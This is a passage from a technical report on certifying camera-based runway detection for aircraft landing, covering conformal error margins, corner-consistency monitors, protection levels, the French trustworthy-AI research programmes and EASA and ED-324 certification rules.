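| Left | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| Right | 160 | 5 | 165 |
| Top | 200 | 3 | 197 |
| Bottom | 230 | 4 | 234 |

Each of the widened box's four sides has at most a 7.5% risk of cutting off part of the runway, so the box contains the whole runway at least 70% of the time. Widening increases the box's area by 46%.

In general, for n calibration images and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

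k = (1 − α/4) · (n + 1), rounded up.

Since k cannot exceed n, the method needs at least 4/α − 1 calibration images. A 70% target needs only 13. A target of one miss in a million would need about four million independent images, so this method, like counting failures directly, needs a very large number of images to prove a very low failure rate.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tested the method on LARD with a 70% target. They trained two standard detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images and calibrated the margins on images from LARD's test set. The margins either add a fixed number of pixels to each side of the predicted box or grow in proportion to the box's size.

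They also proposed conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), a stricter score than ordinary mAP. To count as correct, a box must overlap the true one by at least 0.5 and also satisfy

area shared by both boxes / area of the true box = 1,

which means that it contains the whole runway. The next stage needs this because pose estimation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners.

| Detector | mAP | C-mAP | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side |
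|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, not widened | 96.9% | 0.8% | not reported | none |
| YOLOv5, fixed margin | 92.7% | 56.9% | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional margin | 96.2% | 55.8% | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, not widened | 98.1% | 1.3% | not reported | none |
| YOLOv6, fixed margin | 95.1% | 55.8% | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional margin | 96.7% | 52.7% | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

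Without a margin, almost every box cut off at least a small part of the runway, even though the detectors' mAP scores were close to 100%. With the boxes widened, all four detectors exceeded the 70% target. Zouzou and colleagues attribute this to adding the risks of the four sides, which overstates the total risk when several sides miss in the same image.

C-mAP makes the widened boxes seem to fail more often than they do. If a detector draws one box per image and a share c of the boxes is correct regardless of confidence, precision stays near c while recall rises from 0 to c, so the average precision is about c². For c = 77.1%, this gives 59%, close to the reported C-mAP of 56.9%, and the other three rows match about as well.

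A fixed margin enlarges the box around a distant runway proportionally more than the box around a near one. The left and right margins for YOLOv5 add about 21 pixels in total, which would roughly double the width of a 20-pixel box but widen a 400-pixel box by only about 5%. This probably explains why fixed margins reduce mAP more, since a small box that grows too much no longer overlaps the true one by half. A loose box also makes the corners harder to locate precisely in the next stage, because the crop is mostly grass.

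### Why 70% on average is a weak promise

The guaranteed rate is an average over all the images. Suppose 80% of the calibration images show the runway from nearby and 20% from far away. If the widened boxes contain 80% of the near runways and 30% of the distant ones, the average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70%. This meets a 70% guarantee even though the boxes fail on most distant runways. The misses could also all come from one airport, or occur in a row for ten seconds on a single approach.

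The calculation also assumes that the next image is equally likely to take any place in the order. If the calibration images all show clear weather and the detector is then used in fog, nearly all the errors may be larger than before, and the method would not reveal this. Zouzou and colleagues accept that calibration conditions must match those in use. This is hard to achieve with LARD. Few of the first version's test images are real, and Bougacha and colleagues acknowledge that its method of sampling camera positions produced unrealistic landing scenarios.

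The margin applies only to boxes that the evaluation could pair with a runway. Widening boxes by 9 pixels does not recover a runway the detector missed or correct a box drawn around a river. Zouzou and colleagues also had only one labelled runway in each image, and they warn that widened boxes may overlap in scenes with several.

### Checking the corners against the shape of the runway

Runtime monitoring relies on a network's estimate of its uncertainty about each point. The network that Valentin and colleagues built in 2025 predicts a standard deviation in both directions for each runway corner, and it learns to do this together with predicting the corner's position. Training heavily penalizes a large error paired with a small standard deviation, but it also penalizes large standard deviations, so the network cannot simply report high uncertainty for every corner.

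The check comes from satellite navigation, where it is known as Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree on one position. Four runway corners likewise supply two more numbers than the pose needs. Once the software has the best-fitting pose, it compares the corners the network predicted with those recomputed from the pose and adds up the squared differences:

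S = Σ (predicted − recomputed)² / σ²,

where σ is the network's standard deviation for each number. If the errors are independent, follow a normal curve and match the stated uncertainties, the chance that S exceeds a limit t is e^(−t/2), because there are two spare measurements. A limit of 9.2 would reject 1% of good images, or 12 in a two-minute approach at ten images a second. A limit of 23 would reject one in 100,000.

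The monitor works only if the stated uncertainties are accurate. Uncertainties that are too small increase S and make the monitor reject good images, while ones that are too large reduce S, so the monitor misses faults.

Valentin and colleagues trained three networks on 10,093 LARD images and tested them on 1,261. The best had an average error of 0.5 pixels in crops 224 pixels wide. The one they used in the monitoring tests had an average error of 0.8 pixels, and its uncertainty estimates were about 20% too small, so a range meant to contain 95% of the errors would contain about 90%. They suggest correcting this by enlarging every standard deviation.

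These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers drew the training and test images at random from LARD's training set, which has hundreds of images of each runway, so the network had almost certainly trained on every runway in the test. Daedalean's uncertainties had also been reliable on randomly held-back images, but not on new runways. The researchers also used the runway's known position to place each crop, which assumes a detector that never fails. They call for further tests on real images.

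To test the monitor, the researchers took an error the network had made, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and imposed it on every test image. The values of S for the faulty images were clearly separate from those for the normal ones, which shows that the monitor can catch that error. The researchers did not publish a detection rate for other faults.

Valentin and colleagues point out that the monitor can miss errors that affect all the corners in the same way, because the corners remain consistent with one another. A camera tilted by 0.1 degrees shifts all four by the same few pixels, and the solver fits them almost perfectly with a slightly different attitude. The monitor can also miss the error if the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, because those corners fit the recorded dimensions exactly. The computed position is then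 wrong by the distance between the runways.

A guidance system needs to know the uncertainty in the aircraft's estimated position as well as in the detected runway corners. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to calculate the position uncertainty. Two repeat the position calculation many times with varied errors. The third approximates the camera equations as linear near the estimated pose and needs only one solution. It was about 100 times faster and usually as good, but it understated the uncertainty in some situations. Combining successive images in a filter halved the uncertainty on one landing approach. The filter assumes that errors in successive images are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is typically untrue of a camera system.

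Wayfinder's parent, Acubed, in Sunnyvale, California, appears in both papers as "A³ by Airbus". It funded the 2025 work, and its employee Don Walker co-wrote both papers with researchers from Stanford University. But the 2025 tests used the public LARD images instead of Airbus's private ones, and neither paper describes a flight with the monitor.

### How large an error could pass the check?

A monitor that rejects most faults does not establish how wrong an accepted position might be. Satellite navigation systems address this by computing a protection level, a limit that the true error should exceed only with a stated small probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level is larger than the operation can tolerate, the system reports that it is unavailable.

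Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived such limits for runway images. For each direction,

protection level = g · λ + k · σ.

The first term covers an undetected fault. In this term, λ measures how much the points can disagree before the monitor catches the fault often enough, and g is how far the worst fault moves the position for each unit of disagreement. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position and k is about 4.6 for the chosen risk.

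The simulation used a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with errors of one pixel in a 4,000-pixel image and an accepted risk of one in 100,000. The results for the four corners were poor. At 2 kilometres, where an aircraft on a 3-degree path is little more than 100 metres up, the limit on the distance error was over 700 metres, and the limits on the sideways and height errors were between 24 and 52 metres. Errors in distance and height can cancel in the glideslope deviation, as they did on one of Daedalean's flights, but separate limits for each direction do not account for this.

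Using more points along the runway edges reduces the limit on distance error at 1 kilometre from over 400 metres with four points to under 26 metres with thirty. Taking the aircraft's attitude from another instrument reduces the limits at 2 kilometres to under 140 metres in distance, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height. This second calculation assumes the attitude is exact, but an error of 0.1 degrees would shift every corner in the simulated camera's image by about 13 pixels, compared with the single pixel of noise in the simulation.

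The weakest part is Bruvik and colleagues' assumption that each corner fails independently in one image out of 10,000. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but nobody has comparable records for neural networks. If the assumption is right, two of the four corners would fail together in about six images out of 100 million, which is few enough to ignore. With four corners, the method can only cover single failures anyway.

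The 184-metre mistake suggests otherwise, because it moved both far corners at once. If the network made such double errors in one image out of 100,000, they would use up the entire accepted risk. The 2025 monitor caught that double error, but it may not catch errors that move two corners in other ways. Bruvik and colleagues plan to measure real fault rates and test the method on LARD's real images.

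### Which failures each method would miss

| Failure | Formal verification | Conformal margin | Corner check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise or a small change in brightness | Rules it out for the images analysed, if the proof succeeds | Covers it on average, if calibration images include it | Catches it only if the corners disagree |
| Box cuts off part of the runway | Can miss it, because an overlap of 0.5 allows it | Prevents it at the chosen rate | Catches it only if the corners disagree |
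| One corner far out of place | Rules it out only for very small image changes | Does not address corners | Usually catches it, if the stated uncertainties are right |
| All corners displaced together, or the wrong runway | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fog, glare or an unfamiliar airport | Not covered | The rate no longer holds | Catches it only if the corners disagree |

The corner check is strongest against errors like the one Daedalean's system made when it briefly took a river for a runway. The river's outline is unlikely to match the runway's recorded length and width, so the check would probably reject it. A proof of stability, by contrast, could confirm that the network reliably marks the river as a runway, and a margin would only enlarge the box around it.

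Klushyn and colleagues later added uncertainty estimates to an already trained network and dropped the most uncertain points. They link the good calibration on their landing images to the fact that the views vary little and corners are rarely hidden, which might not hold in a rare event. In 2026, Valentin and colleagues proposed monitoring the network's internal features as well as its output, because an unfamiliar scene might be detectable in those features even when the four corners are consistent with one another. They concede that a network's decisions still can't be fully explained.

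A parallel runway would probably look normal to such a monitor too, because it is a runway. The system needs information from outside the image to detect that mistake. A satellite position accurate to 10 metres would expose a 400-metre error, but it would be unavailable in the landings without satellite signals that Airbus also wants to make possible.

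## 2018–2026: what the demonstrations changed in French research

Much of the research on runway datasets and error limits came from Toulouse, where Airbus had flown ATTOL, and Airbus employees co-wrote many of the papers. ATTOL may have led to the French research agenda on trustworthy AI by showing that a camera can guide an airliner to the ground when nobody knew how to certify such a system. It may instead have supplied an example for an agenda that already existed. Or ATTOL and the research may both have come from the same need, because makers of aircraft, cars and trains all wanted to use learned components and had no way to get them approved.

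If ATTOL caused the research agenda, the programmes should have started after its results, their founders should have cited ATTOL or landing as a reason, and their early test cases should have included landing.

### Programmes older than the results

DEEL's partners signed a first collaboration agreement on 6 March 2018, almost three months before Airbus launched ATTOL, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. IRT Saint Exupéry started the project in France that September. Its partners in Québec were IVADO, a data institute, and CRIAQ, an aerospace research consortium.

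Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' *Transports autonomes* (2019) gives the project's budget as €30 million over five years, while ActuIA gives more than €15 million, which may cover only part of the project. Université Laval's *AI at the heart of aircraft* (2020) reports 7.5 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, for the Québec part.

ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is one of four AI institutes created under a plan President Macron announced in 2018. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* dates ANITI's selection to 24 April 2019. ANITI had €80 million for its first four years and 24 research chairs, according to IRT Saint Exupéry (2020). DEEL had joined ANITI's bid in February 2019, and the presidents of the university and of IRT Saint Exupéry both said this helped the bid succeed.

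| Date | Research and standards | ATTOL |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | First DEEL agreement | |
| June 2018 | | Launch |
| September 2018 | DEEL starts in France | |
| April 2019 | State selects ANITI; DEEL's certification group starts | |
| August 2019 | European standards group WG-114 starts | |
| December 2019 | | First automatic take-offs |
| April 2020 | | First landings by camera |
| June 2020 | | Airbus closes the project |
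| January 2021 | Confiance.ai, a state-backed programme, starts | |
| 2022 | DEEL's certification group chooses landing as a test case | |

Everything in the middle column up to August 2019 predates ATTOL's first automatic flight, so it cannot have been a response to the results. Airbus's plans could still have influenced it. The company was a partner in DEEL and must have been preparing ATTOL before its official launch, so its engineers may have told the other partners that Airbus would one day need to certify a vision system.

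### The reasons the founders gave

In 2019, Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées said DEEL aimed to make AI mature enough to use aboard aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles. The following year, IRT Saint Exupéry wrote that its industrial and academic partners had wanted basic guarantees of robustness and a route to certification when few research teams worked on either. It gave a self-driving vehicle that detects and avoids obstacles as an example of a robust system.

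IRT Saint Exupéry published that account in a press kit less than six months after ATTOL ended, without mentioning ATTOL or landing. If ATTOL's well-publicised flights in the same city had been the reason for the research, they would have been an obvious example to include.

The French state took up the subject through a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), a public investment programme for new technology, on securing and certifying AI systems. PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* traces these programmes to an innovation fund dating from January 2018. Chiaroni, the director of the AI programme, argued in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (2021) that engineers could neither explain deep learning nor guarantee its behaviour, which kept it out of critical industrial products. He illustrated the danger with a self-driving car that makes a wrong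 decision and causes a serious accident.

Chiaroni wanted engineers to collect evidence throughout the design, so that approval would require fewer tests. He also wanted them to assess the data, the algorithm and the electronics as one system. He did not mention landing systems, but both proposals would suit them because nobody can fly enough tests to validate one. He cited EASA's 2020 AI roadmap as one approach to certification.

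Confiance.ai, the technological part of the Grand Défi, is the only large programme that started late enough to have drawn on ATTOL. The launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), lists 13 partners, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. The budget for 2021 to 2024 was €45 million, including €30 million from the state. The partners had spent nine months planning the programme. If they finished before work began in January 2021, they must have started by about April 2020, when ATTOL was making its first landings and Airbus had not yet announced them.

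The partners launched the programme at a Valeo research centre for self-driving cars, where the transport minister linked it to new French rules for such vehicles. Emmanuelle Escorihuela, chair of the programme's steering committee, said that many demonstrators existed but that industrialising them for critical uses was a major challenge. Her description fits both ATTOL and the self-driving cars of the time, and she did not name any demonstrator.

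The early use cases point away from landing too. CEA-List (2021), a French research institute in the programme, lists six:

- understanding a scene from camera images
- inspecting welds
- predicting demand for liquid air
- interpreting aerial photographs
- visual checks in industry
- preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft

The table compares the priorities of the programmes with the uses their members mentioned.

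| Programme | Priorities | Uses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| DEEL | Robustness, explainability, guarantees for certification, collaborative learning | Aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles |
| DEEL's certification group | Specification, data quality, robustness, explainability, verification, resilience, estimating failure probabilities | Drone collision avoidance, railway signals |
| ANITI | AI that people accept, can explain and can certify | Transport, industrial robots |
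| Confiance.ai | Characterising AI, trustworthy design, data and knowledge, systems engineering, embedding in onboard computers | Cars, aviation, energy, manufacturing, defence, shipping |

These priorities cover most of what a landing system would need, but they are general enough to apply to a train's braking system too. When Confiance.ai's members presented their methodology and catalogue of tools in March 2024, CEA-List (2024) described the methodology as applicable to any business. Some members, including Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, did apply their expertise to aviation in MLEAP, a project on certifying machine learning in aircraft, according to LNE's *Vers une certification de la technologie d'apprentissage automatique en aéronautique*.

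### A camera on the taxiway

The closest early link to ATTOL is a 2019 presentation from an ANITI research chair led by Claire Pagetti of ONERA. *New approaches for the certification of AI based systems in civil aeronautics* describes an aircraft that works out its position at an airport from camera images, as ATTOL's aircraft would have to do when taxiing.

The design used two cameras. One program followed fixed landmarks from image to image and calculated how the aircraft had moved. A neural network identified markings, signs and buildings, which another program compared with a certified airport map. The system combined the results with satellite and inertial measurements.

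Pagetti's team then began a conventional safety assessment. If the system gave a wrong position without warning, the aircraft could hit a vehicle or a person, so the team rated this failure as hazardous and required that no single fault could cause it.

The researchers distinguished losing the position from computing a wrong one with high confidence. They described overconfidence as a new type of hazard because it can occur in good conditions when nothing has broken. They compared it to sitting in a stationary train and feeling it move when the train on the next track departs. Daedalean's network later had a similar weakness. It was most overconfident on runways it had not been trained on.

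This research has several connections to ATTOL. The presentation credits some of its images to Airbus, and when ATTOL closed, Airbus listed ONERA as part of the project team. However, Pagetti's team attributed its results to two other projects, SUPER and PHYDIAS, and did not mention ATTOL. Different people at ONERA may have worked on ATTOL and on this research, and Airbus and ONERA had already cooperated on vision-based landing before 2018.

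In September 2020, Pagetti and six co-authors, including Boniol and Chan-Hon-Tong, published *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, an analysis of the gap between computer vision and certification standards. The 2019 presentation shows that Pagetti was already working on the problem before the first landings, although the paper's publication three months after ATTOL closed could make it look like a response.

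*Towards the certification of vision based systems*, another French paper on taxiing, proposes finding the painted lines on the ground with several separate programs, only some of which use machine learning. It argues that this design should be easier to certify than a single network that does everything.

### Drones and trains before runways

DEEL's certification group included people from outside aviation from the start. ANITI's 2019 presentation lists 21 members, of whom three worked for Airbus and six came from the railway company SNCF, the carmaker Renault and the car supplier Continental. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) reports that the group held 48 sessions in which certification experts and AI researchers taught one another their fields.

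Its first test case, ACAS Xu, advises a drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. The original software looks up this advice in tables, using the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Researchers at Stanford University proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks, which would reduce the memory needed from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes.

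The group chose ACAS Xu because it was the simplest situation available. The tables already contain the right answer, so engineers can check the networks against them. They divided the possible inputs into small ranges and tried to prove that, within each range, the network could give only advice that the tables also gave. With the speeds of both aircraft fixed, there were 304,000 ranges. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, compares networks trained in different ways. Verifying the original networks took five days and succeeded for 84% of the ranges, while networks trained with DEEL's deel-lip library took 26 minutes to verify and succeeded for 92%. Where the networks did not reproduce the tables well, a safety net could fall back on the tables.

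A runway detector has no table of correct answers for every possible image, so landing was a natural next step for a group that wanted a harder problem. But in March 2022, almost two years after ATTOL closed, the group's computer vision case was still railway signals, and Pagetti's slides from that month do not mention landing.

Railways had their own reasons for certifying cameras. A ten-car passenger train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 500 metres to stop, so a camera must read signals from far away and in any weather. One type of French signal panel has up to 18 states. The images came from a train that had been making regular runs since September 2017, nine months before Airbus launched ATTOL.

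The rail work also influenced the landing research, at least on data quality. In 2020, Cyril Cappi and Laurent Gardes of SNCF co-wrote a paper on dataset quality for certifying machine learning. They later co-wrote the image requirements for LARD, with Cappi as first author.

The methods for limiting a detector's errors also predate the landing case. By March 2022 the group was already researching robustness and conformal prediction, and it had been using formal verification on ACAS Xu. Landing gave the researchers a harder problem to try these methods on.

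### Why the group turned to landing

Later in 2022 the group chose vision-based landing. Cappi and colleagues explain that landing is safety-critical and that more automation could help an overloaded crew or a single pilot. Airbus had similar aims, but so did the rest of the industry.

The clearest outside influence was Daedalean. In their paper on the LARD 2.0 dataset, Bougacha and colleagues describe their three-stage design as "directly inspired" by the company's. In a 2025 presentation of the dataset, they use Daedalean's system to illustrate the growing interest in camera-based landing in 2022, the year the FAA published its study of that system. Daedalean was also easier to learn from because it had published far more about its system than Airbus had about ATTOL.

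In the same 2025 presentation, the researchers give Airbus's ATTOL project as their first example of efforts to use machine learning in aircraft, and name ONERA as a contributor. Their next example is a Boeing project that detects obstacles during taxiing. They do not say that ATTOL led them to study landing.

Pagetti's 2023 list of the ANITI chair's members includes two Airbus employees, Mélanie Ducoffe and Adrien Gauffriau, who both co-wrote papers on LARD. She does not connect either of them with ATTOL. Landing was then one of the chair's four test cases, alongside ACAS Xu, emergency landings by drones in cities, and a camera system that detects and tracks intruding drones.

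The chair's work on embedding networks in aircraft computers did not depend on landing either. Certification requires an upper limit on a program's running time, so the researchers built ACETONE, a tool that converts a trained network into simple, predictable code. For an ACAS Xu network, the calculated limit was 6.1 million processor cycles, compared with 36.8 million for code from the tool Keras2C. The analysis could not identify which layer Keras2C's code would run next, so it used the time of the slowest layer of that type every time.

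Some of the results went back to Airbus. Ducoffe developed DecoMon, an open-source verification library meant to make formal methods easier for the company's data scientists to use, and Pagetti reports that Airbus business units use it. By 2023 DEEL had made more than 100 deliveries to its industrial partners, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL, le programme en intelligence artificielle robuste et explicable*.

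IRT Saint Exupéry dates DEEL's second phase from January 2024, while the 2025 presentation gives 2025 to 2029. The new phase continues the research on robustness, explainability and embedding, and extends it to text and to combinations of text and images. LARD 2.0 is part of this phase, but the addition of text suggests that the programme is not devoted to landing.

### Which explanation fits best

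ATTOL's results came too late to have caused DEEL, ANITI or the certification group. They may have had some influence on Confiance.ai, but its leaders justified it mainly with other applications. Their silence about ATTOL is only moderate evidence against that influence, because the leaders of a programme with 13 partners have reason not to single out one partner's project. Airbus could also have used ATTOL as an argument in private planning meetings.

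There is only a little direct evidence that ATTOL supplied an example. Bougacha and colleagues used it as one in 2025, five years after the project ended and long after the research priorities were set.

A shared industrial need explains more of the change in French research than any other factor. In July 2019, eight large French companies signed a manifesto on AI for industry, and six of them (Airbus, Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo) later joined Confiance.ai. This explanation is convincing because other industries brought their own problems and data, and rail did so before ATTOL began. Their involvement is stronger evidence than the programme's stated aims, since almost any applied research programme is said to meet industrial needs.

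ATTOL may still have had a narrower effect, on the choice of landing as a research problem in 2022. Airbus was by then working on ATTOL's successor, DragonFly, and employed several of the researchers who built LARD. Airbus's interest may well have helped lead them to choose landing over another railway or drone problem, although the researchers credit Daedalean for the design.

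## 2021–2026: the rules for learned components in aircraft

In late 2026, a manufacturer that wanted approval for a runway detector could follow detailed guidance from EASA, but the formal rules and the supporting industry standard were both unfinished.

EASA published the guidance as concept papers, which tell applicants what it expects to require once it has written rules. The first, published as a draft in April 2021 and in final form that December, covered only systems that assist a person. The second, published in March 2024, added systems that act under a person's supervision. EASA warns that following the second paper does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the guidance to a particular aircraft through special conditions, which are requirements for a design that existing rules do not cover. It said in its AI roadmap that it was already doing so.

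In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on the subject, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal also responds to the AI Act, a general European law whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA has to adapt to aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by September. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and EASA plans a second proposal to adapt these standards to each field of aviation.

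Landing by camera depends on that second step, because EASA's autoland specification does not accept a camera as a source of guidance. According to its terms of reference for the rules, EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications, which could include the autoland specification.

### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they take from a person. The levels in the table come from the 2024 concept paper and a September 2026 overview, which also lists a level 0 (EASA, 2026). The landing examples for levels 1A, 2A and 2B are from EASA, and the others are based on its definitions.

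| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts approach images after a flight |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Displays deviations measured by camera |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between actions | Recommends landing or going around |
| 2A | Acts by itself, but a person can always override it | Continues an automatic landing at decision height unless the pilot intervenes |
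| 2B | Shares tasks and some decisions with a person | Serves as a virtual co-pilot beside a single pilot |
| 3A | Acts by itself, and a person intervenes only when alerted | Lands under remote supervision |
| 3B | Acts without supervision | Lands after both pilots are incapacitated |

The second concept paper covers levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) opened a third for comment from June to 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. An airliner that lands itself in an emergency, as in Airbus's DragonFly project, falls under level 3, where the guidance is least settled.

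These levels do not measure danger. EASA rates Daedalean's landing display as level 1A because it only informs the pilot, but says the display could contribute to failures up to hazardous in severity. On the scale used for airliners, a hazardous failure calls for assurance level B, which EASA does not yet accept for a learned component. Balduzzi and colleagues rated wrong guidance from the same system as major when the pilot can see the runway, which calls for level C. EASA's approval of such a display in an airliner might therefore depend on a single judgement about how reliably a pilot notices the error.

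### What EASA asks an applicant to show

Learning assurance follows the W-shaped process that EASA developed with Daedalean. The 2024 paper breaks it into more detailed, numbered objectives. The applicant must describe who will use the system and for what. The test images must be independent of the training images, so a runway test set must include runways the network has not trained on.

The applicant must then give numerical generalisation bounds and check them on the test images. Training must also be repeatable. In EASA's example, engineers train the network several times on different parts of the data to show that the result does not depend on a few images. Further objectives cover the network's stability under small changes and its robustness in adverse conditions.

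EASA's example also makes the process look more complete than it was. It describes a test set that developers could not access and test results recorded in a summary document. But the FAA's study of the same system, one of the example's two sources, had no labelled test set and used validation images instead. EASA says its examples need not be complete and serve to check that the objectives are practical.

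In safety assessments of ordinary software, engineers rely on development assurance and do not calculate a probability of failure. For a learned component, EASA wants performance measures from which the applicant can obtain "empirical probabilities of each failure mode" that matters to safety. The applicant must also analyse what happens when an input falls outside the operational design domain (ODD) and list the sources of uncertainty.

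Every applicant must do this analysis in full, whatever the AI level. The depth of the remaining evidence depends on the AI level and the severity of failure. At level 1, much of it concerns whether the person gets understandable information in time. At level 2, the applicant must also show that the person can oversee and override the system. If the network cannot be explained well enough, EASA expects other safeguards to deal with the remaining risk.

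EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and networks trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It set these limits because operators have little experience with such systems and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. EASA intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

### ED-324/ARP6983

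The joint committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns is also writing the industry standard, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE International. Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales chair the EUROCAE side. EASA expects to draw on the standard when it decides which methods of meeting its objectives are acceptable.

The most detailed public description of the standard is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA. The first issue allows only supervised learning that is completed before the system enters service. Like EASA's guidance, it goes no higher than level C. It applies to aircraft with or without a crew and to air traffic systems. The committee left human factors and information security for separate reports, and reinforcement learning for a second issue.

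The standard's central unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. For landing, it might contain the runway detector, the software that crops the image and the network that finds the runway's corners. Existing standards still apply to the system around it. Engineers write requirements for the constituent's performance and data instead of tracing each weight to a requirement.

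Once a model is in service, the committee treats it as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. No runway detector is right about every image, so "correct" can only mean that its errors stay within agreed limits. The committee likewise equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. This approach depends on engineers being able to measure whether the component stays within the threshold, so it works badly when the threshold is one failure in a billion hours.

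The first ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. An older EUROCAE page gave the publication date as the end of 2025, and the August 2025 presentation gave a later date of June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In October 2026, the committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, showed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due in June 2027. According to Bougacha and colleagues, one use case will be the drone collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, which was DEEL's first test case.

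### The same detector in two roles

A runway detector with frozen weights could feed software that computes the localizer and glideslope deviations. In its first role, this system would check the ILS while the autopilot follows the radio beam, as it does today. If the camera and the ILS disagreed by more than a set limit, the pilots would receive an alert and decide what to do.

The system can fail in three ways. The camera may give no output, for example in fog, and the aircraft then lands as it would have without it. The camera may be wrong and cause a false alert, which adds to the crew's workload and may lead to an unnecessary go-around. Or the system may stay silent when the ILS is wrong, and the crew then gets no warning from it, as on all airliners today. A safety assessment would probably rate these failures as minor, or as major if a false alert came when the aircraft was close to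 the ground.

That rating holds only while nobody relies on the check. A false alert would be much more dangerous if it automatically disconnected the autopilot 15 metres above the runway. Errors would also be much more dangerous if the manufacturer used the camera to justify a less reliable ILS, or if pilots stopped making their own checks. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much.

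In its second role, the detector is the sole guidance for autoland. The autopilot follows the deviations calculated from the camera, with no ILS to check them against. A glideslope error of 0.7 degrees puts the aircraft 15 metres too high or too low at 1.2 kilometres from the aiming point, which is about 17 seconds away at airliner speed. A pilot who sees the runway may correct this in time. Otherwise, the aircraft may hit the ground short of the runway, so the failure is catastrophic. EASA takes a similar view of Daedalean's system, concluding that connecting it to an autopilot would introduce failures worse than hazardous and raise its AI level.

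| | Cross-check of ILS | Sole guidance for autoland |
|---|---|---|
| AI level | 1A | 2A with a pilot able to override, otherwise 3 |
| Effect of a wrong output | False alert or missed warning | Autopilot flies the wrong path |
| Likely severity | Minor or major | Catastrophic |
| Assurance level | D or C | A |
| Within the current limits of EASA and draft ED-324 | Yes | No |
| Clean landings needed to show the failure rate by counting | 3,000 or 300,000 | 3 billion |

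The figures in the last row come from applying the rule of three to the FAA's severity limits, counting each landing as one flight hour. The network, its weights and its training images are the same in both columns.

The cross-check also needs a less demanding kind of test. Because its output does not steer the aircraft, engineers can test it by replaying recorded approaches and counting the false alerts, which they could not do for ATTOL. But even if none of Wayfinder's 1,800 approaches produced a false alert, that would only show a rate below one in 600. If the failure were classed as major, the rate would have to be below one in 100,000, and the applicant would have to rely on other evidence for most of the difference.

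A manufacturer might try to bring the second role under the limit by adding an independent monitor, such as the check that compares the detected corners with the runway's known shape. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level because another component would catch its errors. EASA currently prohibits this reduction for items inside an AI constituent. The prohibition does not appear in the draft ED-324 as presented, so the two documents may differ on a point that is very important for landing.

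Under Airbus's present plan, the camera starts as an additional and independent source of position, which is close to the first role. But Airbus also hopes the camera will bring autoland to airports without advanced ground equipment. There the aircraft would depend on the camera for at least part of its safety, so a failure would be more severe.

### Which gaps have closed

MLEAP, a project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, studied the methods that EASA's guidance calls for. The partners assessed tools for representative data, generalisation and robustness, and turned the W-shaped process into a practical sequence of development steps, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report.

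| Gap named in 2020–2022 | Status in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying what a runway looks like | Partly closed | EASA requires a defined ODD and data requirements, but the images still supply the rest of the definition |
| Tracing weights to requirements and measuring code coverage | Partly closed | SAE International and EUROCAE set requirements for the whole constituent instead, in a draft |
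| Showing that data are representative | Partly closed | EASA reports methods from MLEAP, but an applicant must still agree with EASA on how much data is enough |
| Generalising to new runways | Partly closed | EASA asks for numerical bounds but lacks accepted methods for some objectives at the highest levels |
| Resisting small changes to the image | Partly closed | Cohen and colleagues obtained proofs, but only for tiny changes and a small network |
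| Recognising unfamiliar images | Partly closed | EASA requires an analysis of inputs outside the ODD; Valentin and colleagues' monitor can miss errors that keep the corners consistent |
| Explaining an output | Partly closed | EASA accepts other safeguards where explanation falls short |
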